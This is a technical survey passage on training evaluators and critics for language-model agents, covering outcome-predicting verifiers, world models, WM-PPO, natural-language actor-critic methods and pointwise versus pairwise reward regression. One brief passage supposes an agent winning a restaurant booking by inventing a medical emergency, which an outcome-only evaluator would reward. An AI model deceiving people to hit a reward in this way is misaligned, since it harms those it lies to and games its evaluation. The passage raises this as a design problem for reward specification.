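The main argument for training an evaluator to predict outcomes is that observed results show whether an action was good, which comparisons and stated values don't establish. The labels record what happened rather than people's opinions, and later events can prove a prediction wrong. Probabilities of success can also be compared across states, so one threshold can serve for all of them. Prediction also separates what an action will lead to from how much somebody wants it, which a preference label combines.

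### The value of an action

In many agent tasks the only reward R comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of a state is then the chance that the policy π succeeds from there:

V(s) = P(R = 1 | s, π)

The value of an action is the expected value of the state s′ that it leads to:

Q(s, a) = E[V(s′) | s, a]

Suppose the restaurant's website immediately confirms 80% of forms, and a confirmed form guarantees a table. The other 20% go into a queue, where the agent still gets a table half the time. The value of filling in the form is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, as in the earlier example.

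In this notation, the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can be interpreted as V(s). We can write Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a), where the *advantage* A is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. Like c(s), V(s) cancels from comparisons within a state, but outcome labels determine it because success is more common in promising states than in hopeless ones.

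The value depends on π, because the outcome depends on how the agent acts afterwards. Phoning a full restaurant, for example, is only useful if the agent can handle the call. The score therefore applies to an action taken by a particular agent, and it becomes outdated as the agent improves.

### Labels from final answers and repeated attempts

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained an early evaluator of this kind, called a verifier. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct from labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. On new problems, it picked the solution it rated highest out of 100, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A version that predicted success after every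 token (a small piece of text) ended up better than one that judged only finished solutions. That version estimated V(s), in the notation above, for partly written solutions.

The labels were easy to produce but imperfect, since some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Selection also got worse once the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Later researchers used the same idea to predict, without running code, whether it works, and to reward models that solve math problems for giving calibrated probabilities that their answers are correct.

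A final answer gives little information about which step helped. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled individual steps by having a second model finish the solution eight times from each step. The soft label is the share of the eight attempts that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. The researchers trained on hard labels because these fit standard language-model training. With the step scores as the reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K, the problem set published by Cobbe and colleagues, compared with 81.8 per cent when the evaluator scored only whole solutions.

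However, hard labels distort the scale. If the completer succeeds from some step 20 per cent of the time, at least one of eight attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83, so an evaluator that fits the hard labels perfectly will output 0.83 for a step with a 0.2 chance of success. Better steps still score higher, so the evaluator can select steps well even when its probabilities are far off.

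Soft labels avoid this error, but they still measure the completer's chance of success. A stronger completer would succeed after more of the weak steps, so those steps would get higher labels. Labels from a stronger model could therefore cause the error described in the previous section, where step evaluators overestimate a weak policy's chance of success.

A single attempt also gives a noisy label. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, point out that a correct action can end in failure because of a mistake many steps later, so the same action gets different labels on different attempts. The variance of one success-or-failure label never exceeds 0.25, however long the task, but the effect of a single action may be tiny by comparison. When success rates are near 50 per cent, two actions need about 800 attempts each before a difference of five percentage points between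 their success rates equals two standard errors.

In long tasks, GRPO's subtraction also stops removing a state's level, because V(s) changes along the way. GRPO compares each attempt with the average result from the shared starting state and applies that comparison to every step, but an agent is much more likely to find the answer after a successful web search than after a failed one. Jiang and colleagues measured this mismatch in a search task and found that it could get worse as they allowed more turns. To reduce it, they pool evidence from actions that mean nearly the same thing. Another remedy is to learn V(s) at every step.

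### Predicting the next observation

An agent learns the final outcome once per attempt but gets a new observation after every action. A *world model* learns from these observations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts what the environment will show next from the history and the agent's action. It covers seven domains, including web search, web pages and Android phones. Since the training target is the real observation, even a failed attempt supplies a label at every step. The trained model can then predict the result of an action that nobody took, which has no outcome label.

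An agent that predicts the web page an action will lead to still has to evaluate that page. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the agent's own language model does this. It proposes several actions in order of preference, the world model predicts the observation after each, and the language model then scores the predictions. If any prediction is unusable, the agent takes the action it ranked first.

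Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, use an evaluator trained on real outcomes instead. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, already trains a *critic* to estimate V(s) by squared error against final results. With results of 0 or 1, that error is the Brier score, so the critic is learning a probability of success. Ordinarily it scores only the states that the agent reaches. Gao and colleagues also apply it to predicted states:

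1. The policy samples four candidate actions.
2. The world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action.
3. A fixed template adds the action and the prediction to the agent's history.
4. The critic scores the resulting state, and this score is the action's estimated value.

The method was tested with a 4-billion-parameter model on two text games. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. ScienceWorld has harder tasks from elementary science. The agent has 40 steps to finish a task and gets a reward of 1 if it finishes and 0 otherwise.

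The first experiment kept an ALFWorld policy fixed and changed only how the agent chose among its four candidates.

| Method of choosing | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| One sampled action, no choice | 54.4 |
| Majority vote | 56.9 |
| Critic, next states from an untrained world model | 61.7 |
| Critic, next states from a trained world model | 66.4 |
| Critic, real next states | 70.4 |

The last method needs a copy of the game to try each action in. Prediction scored four points lower than that method but kept most of the gain. The world model's task was easier here than in the full method, because its training data included one-step trials of actions the policy had not chosen.

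The world model's errors were concentrated in observations that revealed new objects. It predicted only 26 per cent of these exactly, compared with 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen. Nobody can know what is in a closed drawer, so the right forecast is a spread of possibilities. The method instead uses a single prediction, built by always choosing the most likely next word. For the booking form, that prediction would presumably be the confirmation page, so the form would score 1.0 instead of 0.90. The method also overvalues an action that will probably turn out well but occasionally ends in disaster.

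The critic was also weak on close comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimated the true values of candidate pairs by playing on from each action to the end three times. The estimates differed in 195 pairs, and the critic put only 57 per cent of these in the right order. The median gap between the critic's two values was just 0.008, so small errors in either value could reverse the order. Its accuracy was 71 per cent in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps, and it got 11 of 12 right when one action had succeeded in all three attempts and the other in none. With only three attempts per action, some of the apparent mistakes are probably noise in the estimates.

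### Training on predicted values

The full method, WM-PPO, uses the order of the values to train the policy and their level to train the critic. Training makes the highest-valued candidate more likely and the others less likely. The mean of the four values is an extra target for the critic, since V(s) is the average value of the actions the policy would take. The critic still learns mainly from real outcomes.

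Because small gaps are unreliable, Gao and colleagues check the comparisons against real outcomes throughout training. For each task, the policy plays one full attempt. The researchers then return to three random points in it, have the policy try a different action where it can, and let it play on to the end. Each pair of attempts tests whether the action with the higher predicted value really did better. They sort the pairs into three groups by the size of the value gap and compute the average of

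(R₁ − R₂) × sign(q₁ − q₂)

in each group, where R is the real result and q the predicted value. A group with a high average gets a large weight in later training, and a group with no gain gets none. Late in ScienceWorld training, comparisons with large gaps favoured the better action in 84 per cent of the pairs whose outcomes differed. Comparisons with smaller gaps were close to chance.

This check requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. The researchers could replay a game up to any step, but an agent that has emailed a restaurant cannot unsend the email.

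The table gives success rates after training, when the policy acts alone without the critic or the world model.

| Training method | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, similar number of real steps | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO, more real steps | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| SO-PPO, a refinement of PPO | 86.5 | 46.5 |
| PaW, which trains the policy to predict observations | 85.4 | 35.6 |
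| Action values learned directly from outcomes | 84.4 | 46.1 |
| WM-PPO, comparisons only | 88.4 | 47.2 |
| WM-PPO, comparisons only, world model not updated | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| WM-PPO, full method | 87.5 | 52.9 |

WM-PPO clearly beats ordinary PPO with a similar amount of interaction. On ALFWorld, several refinements of PPO do about as well as WM-PPO. On ScienceWorld, the full method leads SO-PPO, the best of the other established methods, by about 6 points when each policy gives its most likely response, but by only about 2 when the policies sample their responses. GRPO, SO-PPO, PaW and the version with a fixed world model were each trained only once. WM-PPO took 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO for a similar number of steps, so it suits tasks where interaction is slow or expensive.

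PaW also learns to predict observations, but not to evaluate what they imply about success. It did no better than PPO on ScienceWorld. An agent that predicts observations seems to need to evaluate them too.

The rows for direct action values and comparisons-only training differ only in whether the model predicts the next state. The world model compared actions more accurately at large gaps on ScienceWorld, at 85 per cent against 76, but final success differed by only 1.1 points there and 4 points on ALFWorld, less than the variation between runs. The case for valuing candidate actions by their chance of success is therefore stronger than the case for predicting the next observation first.

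The full method's lead on ScienceWorld comes from the extra critic target, which raised success from 47.2 to 52.9 per cent. So information about the level of the values improved training, even though the policy itself learned only from their order. A purely comparative method would discard that information.

The world model, like the critic, went out of date if it wasn't updated during training. What a microwave does to a mug doesn't depend on the policy, but a better policy reaches new rooms and tries new actions, and the old world model predicted these badly. Late in ScienceWorld training, the fixed model's large-gap comparisons were right 53 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 88 to 93 per cent with continued updates.

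Gao and colleagues tested how well the values ordered actions and how closely the critic fitted real results, but they did not report calibration. The critic's output can fall below 0 or above 1. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent must pick a non-living thing and move it into a box. If it picks air, it can no longer succeed, and none of 24 real attempts did. The critics from three training runs valued that choice at between 0.03 and 0.34. They valued walking to the hallway at between 0.54 and 0.80, and 19 of 24 attempts succeeded from there. All three critics ranked the two actions correctly, but their values would give quite different estimates if used as probabilities of success.

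### Futures written in words

A low numerical value doesn't show the policy how to improve the action. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the value with a written forecast of the action's outcome and a critique. One language model performs every role, using different prompts.

The *language successor model* takes a state and an action and writes a short summary of what will happen, up to whether the agent succeeds. Its training adapts the Bellman equation, which for ordinary values is

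Q(s, a) = r + E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward and a′ is the policy's next action. The equation lets an evaluator learn from single steps, using its own estimate for everything later. The *language Bellman backup* does the same with text. After a real step, the model reads the actual next state s′, writes a summary of the future from there, and merges the observed step and that summary into one description. The successor model learns to write this description from s and a alone.

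Training can therefore reuse old steps without replaying each attempt to the end. But if the summary of what happens later is wrong, the error enters the training target and can spread back to earlier actions.

The *evaluator* reads one or more predicted futures and writes whether the action was the best available and, if not, how to improve it. The model then revises the action, and the policy learns to produce the revised action directly. In one example from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, a customer wants a couple of exchanges. The agent is about to change an order, which the rules allow only once. In the predicted future, the customer's next request fails. In the revised action, the agent first asks whether the customer wants anything else changed.

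Hong and colleagues compared the method with PPO and GRPO on two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters. All figures in the table are success rates in per cent.

| Model and method | Hard mathematics | Twenty Questions | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| 7B, GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| 7B, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
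| 32B, PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| 32B, GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| 32B, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The gains are largest for the smaller model and for tasks with many turns. The method treats a mathematics solution as a single action, so there is no later interaction to predict.

The written evaluator predicted outcomes less accurately than an ordinary critic trained on the same conversations to output a single number. Hong and colleagues had a separate language model turn each written critique into a probability of success, then measured explained variance, the share of the variation in real results that the predictions account for. On 100 held-out retail conversations, the written evaluator scored 0.33 and the ordinary critic 0.41. The written evaluator scored only 0.18 without training, so the language Bellman backup did improve its predictions.

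Hong and colleagues reply that the text is meant to improve the policy. They did not train a policy with that ordinary critic, so the experiments don't isolate the benefit of words over numbers. They also tried sampling several actions and training the policy on the one with the best written evaluation. On the retail test, this reached 29 per cent with the smaller model, compared with 42 per cent when the model used the critique to revise its action. With the larger model, the figures were 51 and 56 per cent. Much of the benefit seems to come from the critique's advice, which a score cannot contain.

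The evaluator's verdict also depends on which other actions are available. If a restaurant is full, joining the waiting list may fail seven times in ten and still get a "yes" because it is the best option. The chance of success has to come from the predicted futures, but the experiments used only one per action, which can show success or failure but not how often each would happen. Sampling many futures and counting the successes would estimate the probability, but would take more computation.

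Hong and colleagues prove that, after ideal training, an order-preserving function connects the written values to the true Q. The proof assumes that merging two descriptions acts like a weighted sum in the model's internal representation, which they admit is difficult to ensure. It also assumes that different representations produce different texts, because it has to recover the representation from the text. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees the order of the actions but doesn't provide the function needed to turn a critique into a probability.

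### Progress in unfamiliar environments

An evaluator trained in one environment may be useless in another. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called RewardPrediction, which contains 2,454 sequences of actions and observations from five environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, a text-adventure game, a simulated shop and a block-stacking puzzle. After each step, the evaluator must estimate how close the agent is to its goal.

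Shen and colleagues built one kind of evaluator by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of sequences. Their own method, StateFactory, needs no such training. It uses a 20-billion-parameter language model to list the objects in the current state with their attributes, such as a potato's temperature and location. It does the same for the goal and scores progress by how well the two lists match.

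The benchmark measures error by

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true progress. D is 0 for perfect correlation and 0.707 for none.

| Evaluator | Average error D |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all five environments | 0.282 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| Language-model judge, 20 billion parameters | 0.322 |
| Fine-tuned on ALFWorld only | 0.476 |
| Fine-tuned on the shop only | 0.597 |

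Shen and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models were accurate in environments they had trained on, but that their error rose by an average of 138 per cent in new ones. The model trained on the shop had an error of 0.242 there and 0.707 on ALFWorld, no better than predictions unrelated to progress. StateFactory was nearly as accurate as the model trained on all the environments. It also helped an agent choose among candidate actions, raising its success rate from 34 to 56 per cent on ALFWorld and from 23 to 35 per cent on ScienceWorld.

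These results don't show that the ranking loss caused the poor transfer, because Shen and colleagues did not train a similar model on ratings, and StateFactory relies on a much larger language model. It is fairer to compare StateFactory with the judge of the same size, which read the whole history and gave a score directly. StateFactory's explicit list of objects reduced the average error modestly, from the judge's 0.322 to 0.297.

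A low error also doesn't show that the scores are calibrated, because adding a constant to every prediction in a sequence, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the offset and scale of the scores, which ranking may fail to learn.

The labels aren't probabilities either. Step t in a successful expert sequence of T steps gets t/T, while every step in a sequence of random actions gets 0. An expert who has just walked to the counter where the potato lies gets a label of 0.17, but may be almost certain to finish. An agent that picked air in the ScienceWorld task may have completed several useful steps but have no chance of finishing.

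Equating progress with elapsed steps is a human choice, and so is every definition of success in this section. An agent might get the table by inventing a medical emergency, and an evaluator that predicts only whether there will be a table would score the lie highly if it works. τ-bench addresses this by rewarding an agent only when it reaches the right result without breaking the shop's rules. A critic trained on that reward combines the result and the rules in one number, so it needs new labels when the rules change. A world model's forecasts remain usable, because a change in the rules need not change what the customer will say next, but someone still has to decide which predicted outcomes are acceptable.

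## The same reward data fitted as ratings and as differences

Most of the experiments described so far changed both the labels and the training loss. People's comparisons and grades are different judgments, so when a model trained on one beats a model trained on the other, either the labels or the loss could be the reason. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same numerical rewards to train both evaluators. They fit one to the rewards and the other to the differences between rewards in the same state, then check which chooses better actions.

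### Two losses for one data set

Suppose the data contain n states with m actions in each, so N = nm actions in all. Let rᵢⱼ be the observed reward for action j in state i, and let f(s, a) be the evaluator's score. *Value regression* is rating with squared error. It minimises the average, over all N actions, of

(f(sᵢ, aᵢⱼ) − rᵢⱼ)²

*Value difference regression* minimises the average, over all pairs of actions in the same state, of

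[f(sᵢ, aᵢⱼ) − f(sᵢ, aᵢₖ) − (rᵢⱼ − rᵢₖ)]²

If two answers to a prompt received rewards of 7 and 4, value regression pulls their scores towards 7 and 4. Value difference regression pulls the gap between the scores towards 3, so scores of 103 and 100 fit just as well.

The difference loss preserves the unit of reward because it uses the size of each gap. Training only on wins and losses may not preserve that unit. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the learned reward had an arbitrary scale, and the researchers rescaled it to a standard deviation of 0.05 every 100,000 steps.

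The two losses are closely related. Let e be the evaluator's error on an action and ē its average error in that state. Then

average of e² = ē² + average of (e − ē)²

Value regression minimises both terms on the right, while value difference regression minimises only the last one, up to a constant factor. Value difference regression therefore amounts to rating after subtracting each state's average error. This also means it takes little compute. A prompt with 512 answers has 130,816 pairs, but an identity in *Gradient Aligned Regression via Pairwise Losses* (Zhu, 2024) gives the exact loss from the 512 errors alone.

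### A prompt part that cancels

Dropping ē² helps when part of the reward depends on the prompt in a way that the evaluator cannot learn. Lee and colleagues assume that the true average reward has the form

r\*(s, a) = f\*(s, a) + b(s)

The evaluator can represent f\*, the part that depends on the action. The prompt part b(s) can be any function of the state.

They prove that value regression can fail in this setting, using an example with two states and two actions. The example can be restated as a grading problem with two questions, equally common in the data, and grades from 0 to 8.

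| | Worked solution | Bare answer | Worked solutions as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 7 | 6 | 25% |
| Hard question | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Average grade in the data | 2.5 | 4.5 | 50% |

The worked solution scores one point higher than the bare answer on both questions. In the notation above, f\* is 1 for a worked solution and 0 for a bare answer, and b is 6 for the easy question and 0 for the hard one. The prompt part, b, cancels when we subtract one score from the other, as in the easy question: 7 − 6 = (1 + 6) − (0 + 6) = 1.

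Suppose training has to choose between two evaluators that both ignore the question. Evaluator 1 scores worked solutions 1 and bare answers 0. Evaluator 2 scores them 2.5 and 4.5, their average grades. The mean squared error is 18 for evaluator 1 and 6.75 for evaluator 2, so value regression selects evaluator 2, which gives the worse answer to each question the higher score. Bare answers have the higher average only because most of them are answers to the easy question, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Value difference regression selects evaluator 1, because its score for a worked solution minus its score for a bare answer is 1, which is exactly right, while the same difference for evaluator 2 is −2.

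More data makes value regression more likely to fail. By the bounds in the proof, with 100 sampled questions it picks the wrong evaluator at least 99.98 per cent of the time, however many answers each question has. When it does, its regret is one eighth of the maximum reward. Value difference regression needs only one question with both kinds of answer to pick the right evaluator. With ten questions and two answers to each, it has zero regret at least 99 per cent of the time.

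The example assumes an evaluator that cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones. A real reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn much of b(s) from it, so the damage should usually be smaller.

### Error bounds for a finite list of evaluators

Lee and colleagues also give general bounds on the *centred error*, which is the mean squared difference between the scores and the true rewards after each has had its own average in that state subtracted. This error ignores the average level in each state and measures only how well the evaluator captures differences between actions.

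If training picks one of K evaluators, the bounds below hold with probability at least 1 − δ, leaving out constant factors except the 2 in front of ε:

Value regression: 2ε + [(F² + FR)/n + σ²/N] log(K/δ)

Value difference regression: [F²/n + (σ² + FR)/N] log(K/δ)

Here F is the largest score any evaluator gives, R is the largest reward, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the rewards. The misspecification ε is the mean squared error of the best evaluator on the list, including errors in level. In the grading example, ε is 6.75.

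More data shrinks every term except ε, which appears only in the bound for value regression. That bound divides FR by the number of states, while the bound for value difference regression divides it by the total number of actions, which makes the term eight times smaller when each prompt has eight answers. The difference matters when rewards vary much more between prompts than between answers to one prompt. Both bounds include F²/n, because extra answers to the same prompts cannot replace new prompts.

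These are upper limits, and value regression can do much better than its limit. If the prompt part is unrelated to which actions the data contain, it may not distort the action scores at all, even when ε is large.

A small centred error implies a small regret if the data cover the relevant actions. When the centred error is at most γ², always taking the top-scoring action has a regret of at most 2γ√(C − 1). The coverage number C is large when the data rarely contain an action that some evaluator scores highest. For example, if the rarest such action makes up a tenth of the data in every state, C is 10 and the regret is at most 6γ.

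The advantage of differencing depends on the assumption that b(s) is the same for every action in a state. Without it, Lee and colleagues prove that every learning method has, in the worst case, a regret of at least a constant times

√(Cε) + R√(C log K / N)

The assumption can easily fail for probabilities of success. When a restaurant is nearly always full, every action's success rate is close to zero, so the gaps between actions shrink along with the level. Lee and colleagues leave open how well the assumption holds for language models.

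### Lower bias, sometimes higher variance

Many evaluators are linear in their last step, with a score that is a weighted sum of d features of the state and action. For linear evaluators neither loss is always better. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

Value regression: ε + ε₁d/n + ε₂d/n² + σ²d/N + R²α²d/N²

Value difference regression: σ²d′/N + R²α′²d′/N²

The terms with ε, ε₁ and ε₂ come from misspecification, and all three are zero if some linear evaluator fits the true reward exactly. The number d′ counts the independent directions in which the features of actions in the same state differ, so it is at most d. The numbers α and α′ measure how unevenly the data cover the features and the feature differences.

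A small example, adapted from one by Lee and colleagues, shows where the extra variance comes from. It has one state and one feature, which equals 1 for an ordinary action and 2 for a rare action that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The evaluator must learn a weight θ, whose true value is 1, so the actions are worth 1 and 2.

Value regression learns about θ from every observation. Even the ordinary actions show that θ is about 1, which implies that the rare action is worth about 2. Value difference regression learns only from pairs that contain both actions, which are about 2 per cent of all pairs. The coverage numbers reflect this difference, with α² at 3.9 and α′² at 50.5.

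Adding a prompt part of −3 makes the actions worth −2 and −1. The rare action is still better by 1, but value regression fits a weight of about −1.94 and scores the actions −1.94 and −3.88, which puts them in the wrong order. Differencing still finds a weight near 1, given enough pairs. Value regression's extra precision and its bias both come from using the absolute level. An intercept could account for the −3, but value regression would then also have to learn θ from the rare action.

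Uneven coverage can also favour differencing. If the rare feature belongs to the state, not the action, it cancels from every difference, and α can be far larger than α′. The leading noise term doesn't determine which method is better either, because although d′ is at most d, a sharper bound for value regression replaces d with a number no larger than d′ when there is no misspecification.

### A test with both effects under control

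Lee and colleagues then simulated a problem in which they could vary the bias and the variance separately. Each training set had 200 states, and for each state they sampled eight actions from a set of eight possible actions. An action's value depended on which half of the set it was in, and the better half varied from state to state. In each state, they sampled mostly from one half, with a small chance of drawing an action from the other. The true action values had a typical size of 1, and the researchers added a prompt part of typical size β to the rewards.

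The table gives the regret of value regression minus the regret of value difference regression, averaged over eight versions of the problem. A positive number means that value difference regression had lower regret.

| Prompt part β | Other half: 0% chance | 2% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.0040 | −0.0007 | −0.0001 |
| 0.25 | −0.8330 | +0.0014 | +0.0033 | +0.0000 |
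| 0.5 | −0.8154 | +0.0188 | +0.0157 | +0.0002 |
| 1 | −0.7472 | +0.0813 | +0.0592 | +0.0012 |
| 2 | −0.5686 | +0.2485 | +0.1978 | +0.0045 |

Without a prompt part, value regression did very slightly better than differencing in all eight versions whenever both halves appeared in the data. With a 2 per cent chance of sampling the other half, only about 30 of the 200 states contain a comparison between the halves, but these comparisons were nearly enough for differencing to catch up. Once β reached 0.5, differencing was clearly ahead in the 2 per cent column, and its lead grew with β.

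Differencing failed badly only when the data never compared the two halves. In that case, value regression could still learn from the levels, because different states had different halves in the data. So for differencing, whether the data includes the relevant comparison at all matters more than how much the actions vary in total. When the researchers made the true value depend on a feature that the data covered evenly, both methods had a regret of 0.0003, even with a 2 per cent chance of sampling the other half.

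A developer who doesn't know the size of the prompt part can mix the two losses:

(1 − w) × value regression loss + w × value difference regression loss

Lee and colleagues chose w by cross-validation, using the difference loss on held-out states. The mixture's regret was close to the better method's throughout the grid as long as the data included both halves of the comparison. If either half was missing, the mixture did worse than the better method, because the held-out states lacked the same comparison.

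### Choosing among a language model's answers

For the next experiment, which used real text, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from seven sources, including chat logs, mathematics problems and programming tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 1,000 answers to each prompt. Three existing reward models supplied the numerical rewards: ArmoRM and two Skywork models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen3. The new evaluators were linear functions of 3,072 numbers taken from the Llama model's internal state. They trained on 800 prompts, with between 2 and 512 scored answers per prompt, and then chose the best of 1,000 answers to each of the other 200 prompts.

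With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, differencing had lower regret than fitting ratings under all three reward models. With 512, regret was 9.7 per cent lower for Skywork-Llama, 13.0 per cent lower for Skywork-Qwen3 and 24.0 per cent lower for ArmoRM. Both methods used the same answers, and differencing needed only a sample of 8,192 pairs per prompt at the largest size.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the better loss depends on how many scored answers each prompt has. This fits the variance account. With two answers per prompt, differencing must learn 3,072 weights from only 800 differences, while value regression has 1,600 rewards to learn from. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and few developers have 64 scored answers to every prompt.

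Differencing may also have helped because the Skywork models learned from preference pairs, which could make part of their prompt-level variation arbitrary. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest gain came with ArmoRM, which learned its component scores from ratings. A simpler possibility is that the prompts were too varied for a linear evaluator to represent their reward levels well. If so, training the whole network as a reward model might shrink the advantage.

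### From search values to pairs

Before this analysis, some developers already turned numerical values into pairs, mainly because they did not trust the exact numbers. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems with *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which the policy proposes several possible next steps and the search continues the promising ones to a final answer. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. A step's value is the average result of the attempts that pass through it, so if 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the value is 0.5.

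Guan and colleagues argue that such values separate good steps from bad ones reliably but cannot rank the good steps among themselves. They therefore trained their step evaluator on pairs:

1. For each step, take the two candidates with the highest values and the two with the lowest.
2. Keep the high ones only if they led to a correct answer, and the low ones only if they led to a wrong answer.
3. Pair each high candidate with each low one and train with the Bradley–Terry loss.

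The two candidates in a pair share the same earlier steps, except at the final answer, where a pair is two whole solutions to the same problem. For comparison, the researchers trained a second evaluator to predict the search values with a squared-error loss. Each evaluator then guided the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Training of the step evaluator | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Olympiad Bench (%) |
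|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search values, squared error | 88.2 | 46.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Pairs, Bradley–Terry loss | 89.4 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 65.3 |

Training on pairs scored higher than training on ratings in all seven tests that Guan and colleagues ran, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. These margins are small. The gain on AIME, a competition for strong school students, is one problem out of 30, and the gain on MATH is six out of 500. The pairs also contained only the clearest cases, so some of the gain may come from leaving out ambiguous steps rather than from changing the loss.

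Lee and colleagues removed that confound in a smaller experiment. They took search values for 1,000 competition problems and trained both evaluators on the same selected steps, one to predict the values and the other to rank the pairs. On 100 test problems, with linear evaluators, search solved 16 when guided by the pair-trained evaluator and 15 when guided by the value-trained one. With small neural networks, it solved 13 and 10. These differences are well within chance, particularly as each method had only one search run, so the experiment gives little support to either method.

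Other papers also train evaluators on comparisons. *MASPRM* (2025) uses search values to compare pairs of actions from the same state, then trains an evaluator for teams of language-model agents on those comparisons. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) trains an evaluator to rank steps by value, with a required margin between them. It reports an 11.6 per cent improvement in accuracy over earlier methods in one test on MATH problems.

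### The cost in calibration

Adding any function c(s) of the state to the scores leaves the difference loss unchanged, as it does the Bradley–Terry loss. In a linear evaluator, an intercept or a feature that is the same for every action in a state therefore has no effect on the loss. The usual penalty on large weights then sets the weights of such features to zero, so the penalty, rather than the rewards, determines the level of the scores.

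In the grading example, evaluator 1 gives the worked solution a score of 1 and the bare answer a score of 0 on both questions. A developer who accepts answers scoring at least 4 would reject every answer, including the worked solution with a grade of 7.

Evaluator 2, by contrast, is perfectly calibrated on these data but chooses the worse answer every time. The answers it scores 4.5 have an average grade of 4.5, and those it scores 2.5 average 2.5. The same threshold would accept every bare answer, including those graded 0. Value regression therefore does not guarantee useful scores when the evaluator cannot represent the prompt part.

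Lee and colleagues measured regret rather than calibration. Their language-model test shows that differencing led to better answers, but not whether either evaluator's scores were close to the actual rewards. Guan and colleagues also report only how many problems their system solved. Their evaluator keeps scores between −1 and 1, which limits how far they can shift, but training on clear-cut pairs should push them towards the two ends. A step with a 60 per cent chance of success could then score close to 1 if the alternatives usually fail. This can also affect the search, which uses the score as a step's starting value and then updates it with real results.

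Numerical rewards, unlike human comparisons, contain the missing level, so a developer can recover it. One way is to train a model on differences, subtract its scores from the observed rewards, and train a second model to predict the remainder from the prompt. In the grading example, the remainder is 6 for the easy question and 0 for the hard one, and adding it back gives all four grades exactly. On new prompts, the predicted rewards would be only as accurate as the second model's prediction of the level. Lee and colleagues did not try this.

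Another option is to train with both kinds of loss. Zhu adds two losses on differences to an ordinary regression loss, though only for data without noise. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected human preferences for answers that already had ratings, and combined Bradley–Terry and regression training in a model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench. RewardBench tests only comparisons, so the score doesn't show whether the model kept a usable scale. Lee and colleagues' mixture also retains some information about the level whenever w is below 1. But they chose w by the difference loss, which ignores the level, and it approached 1 as the prompt part grew. A developer who needs calibrated scores would have to choose w by a measure that includes the level, such as squared error on held-out rewards.

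## Judges trained to give ratings on a fixed scale

A judge trained on grades can learn the level of its scores as well as their order, whereas one trained on differences has to get the level from another source. A language model can give grades without any added components because it can already write numbers.

### Reading a rating from token probabilities

Suppose a prompt shows the judge an answer, asks for a grade from 0 to 9 and ends with "Score:". The model assigns a number called a logit to every token that could come next. Taking only the logits z₀ to z₉ of the ten digits, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

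p(k) = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₀) + … + e^(z₉))

The rating is the mean grade:

r(s, a) = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Suppose a judge gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2. The mean is 6.7, or 0.74 after dividing by 9. For a second answer, the probabilities might be 0.5 for 6, 0.3 for 5 and 0.2 for 4, with a mean of 5.3. If the judge reported only its most likely digit, both answers would get a 6. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes this argument for using the mean. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean consistently beat the most likely digit, whether judges rated single answers, compared pairs or ranked lists. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that such soft scores usually work better, but no range of grades was reliably best across judges and data sets.

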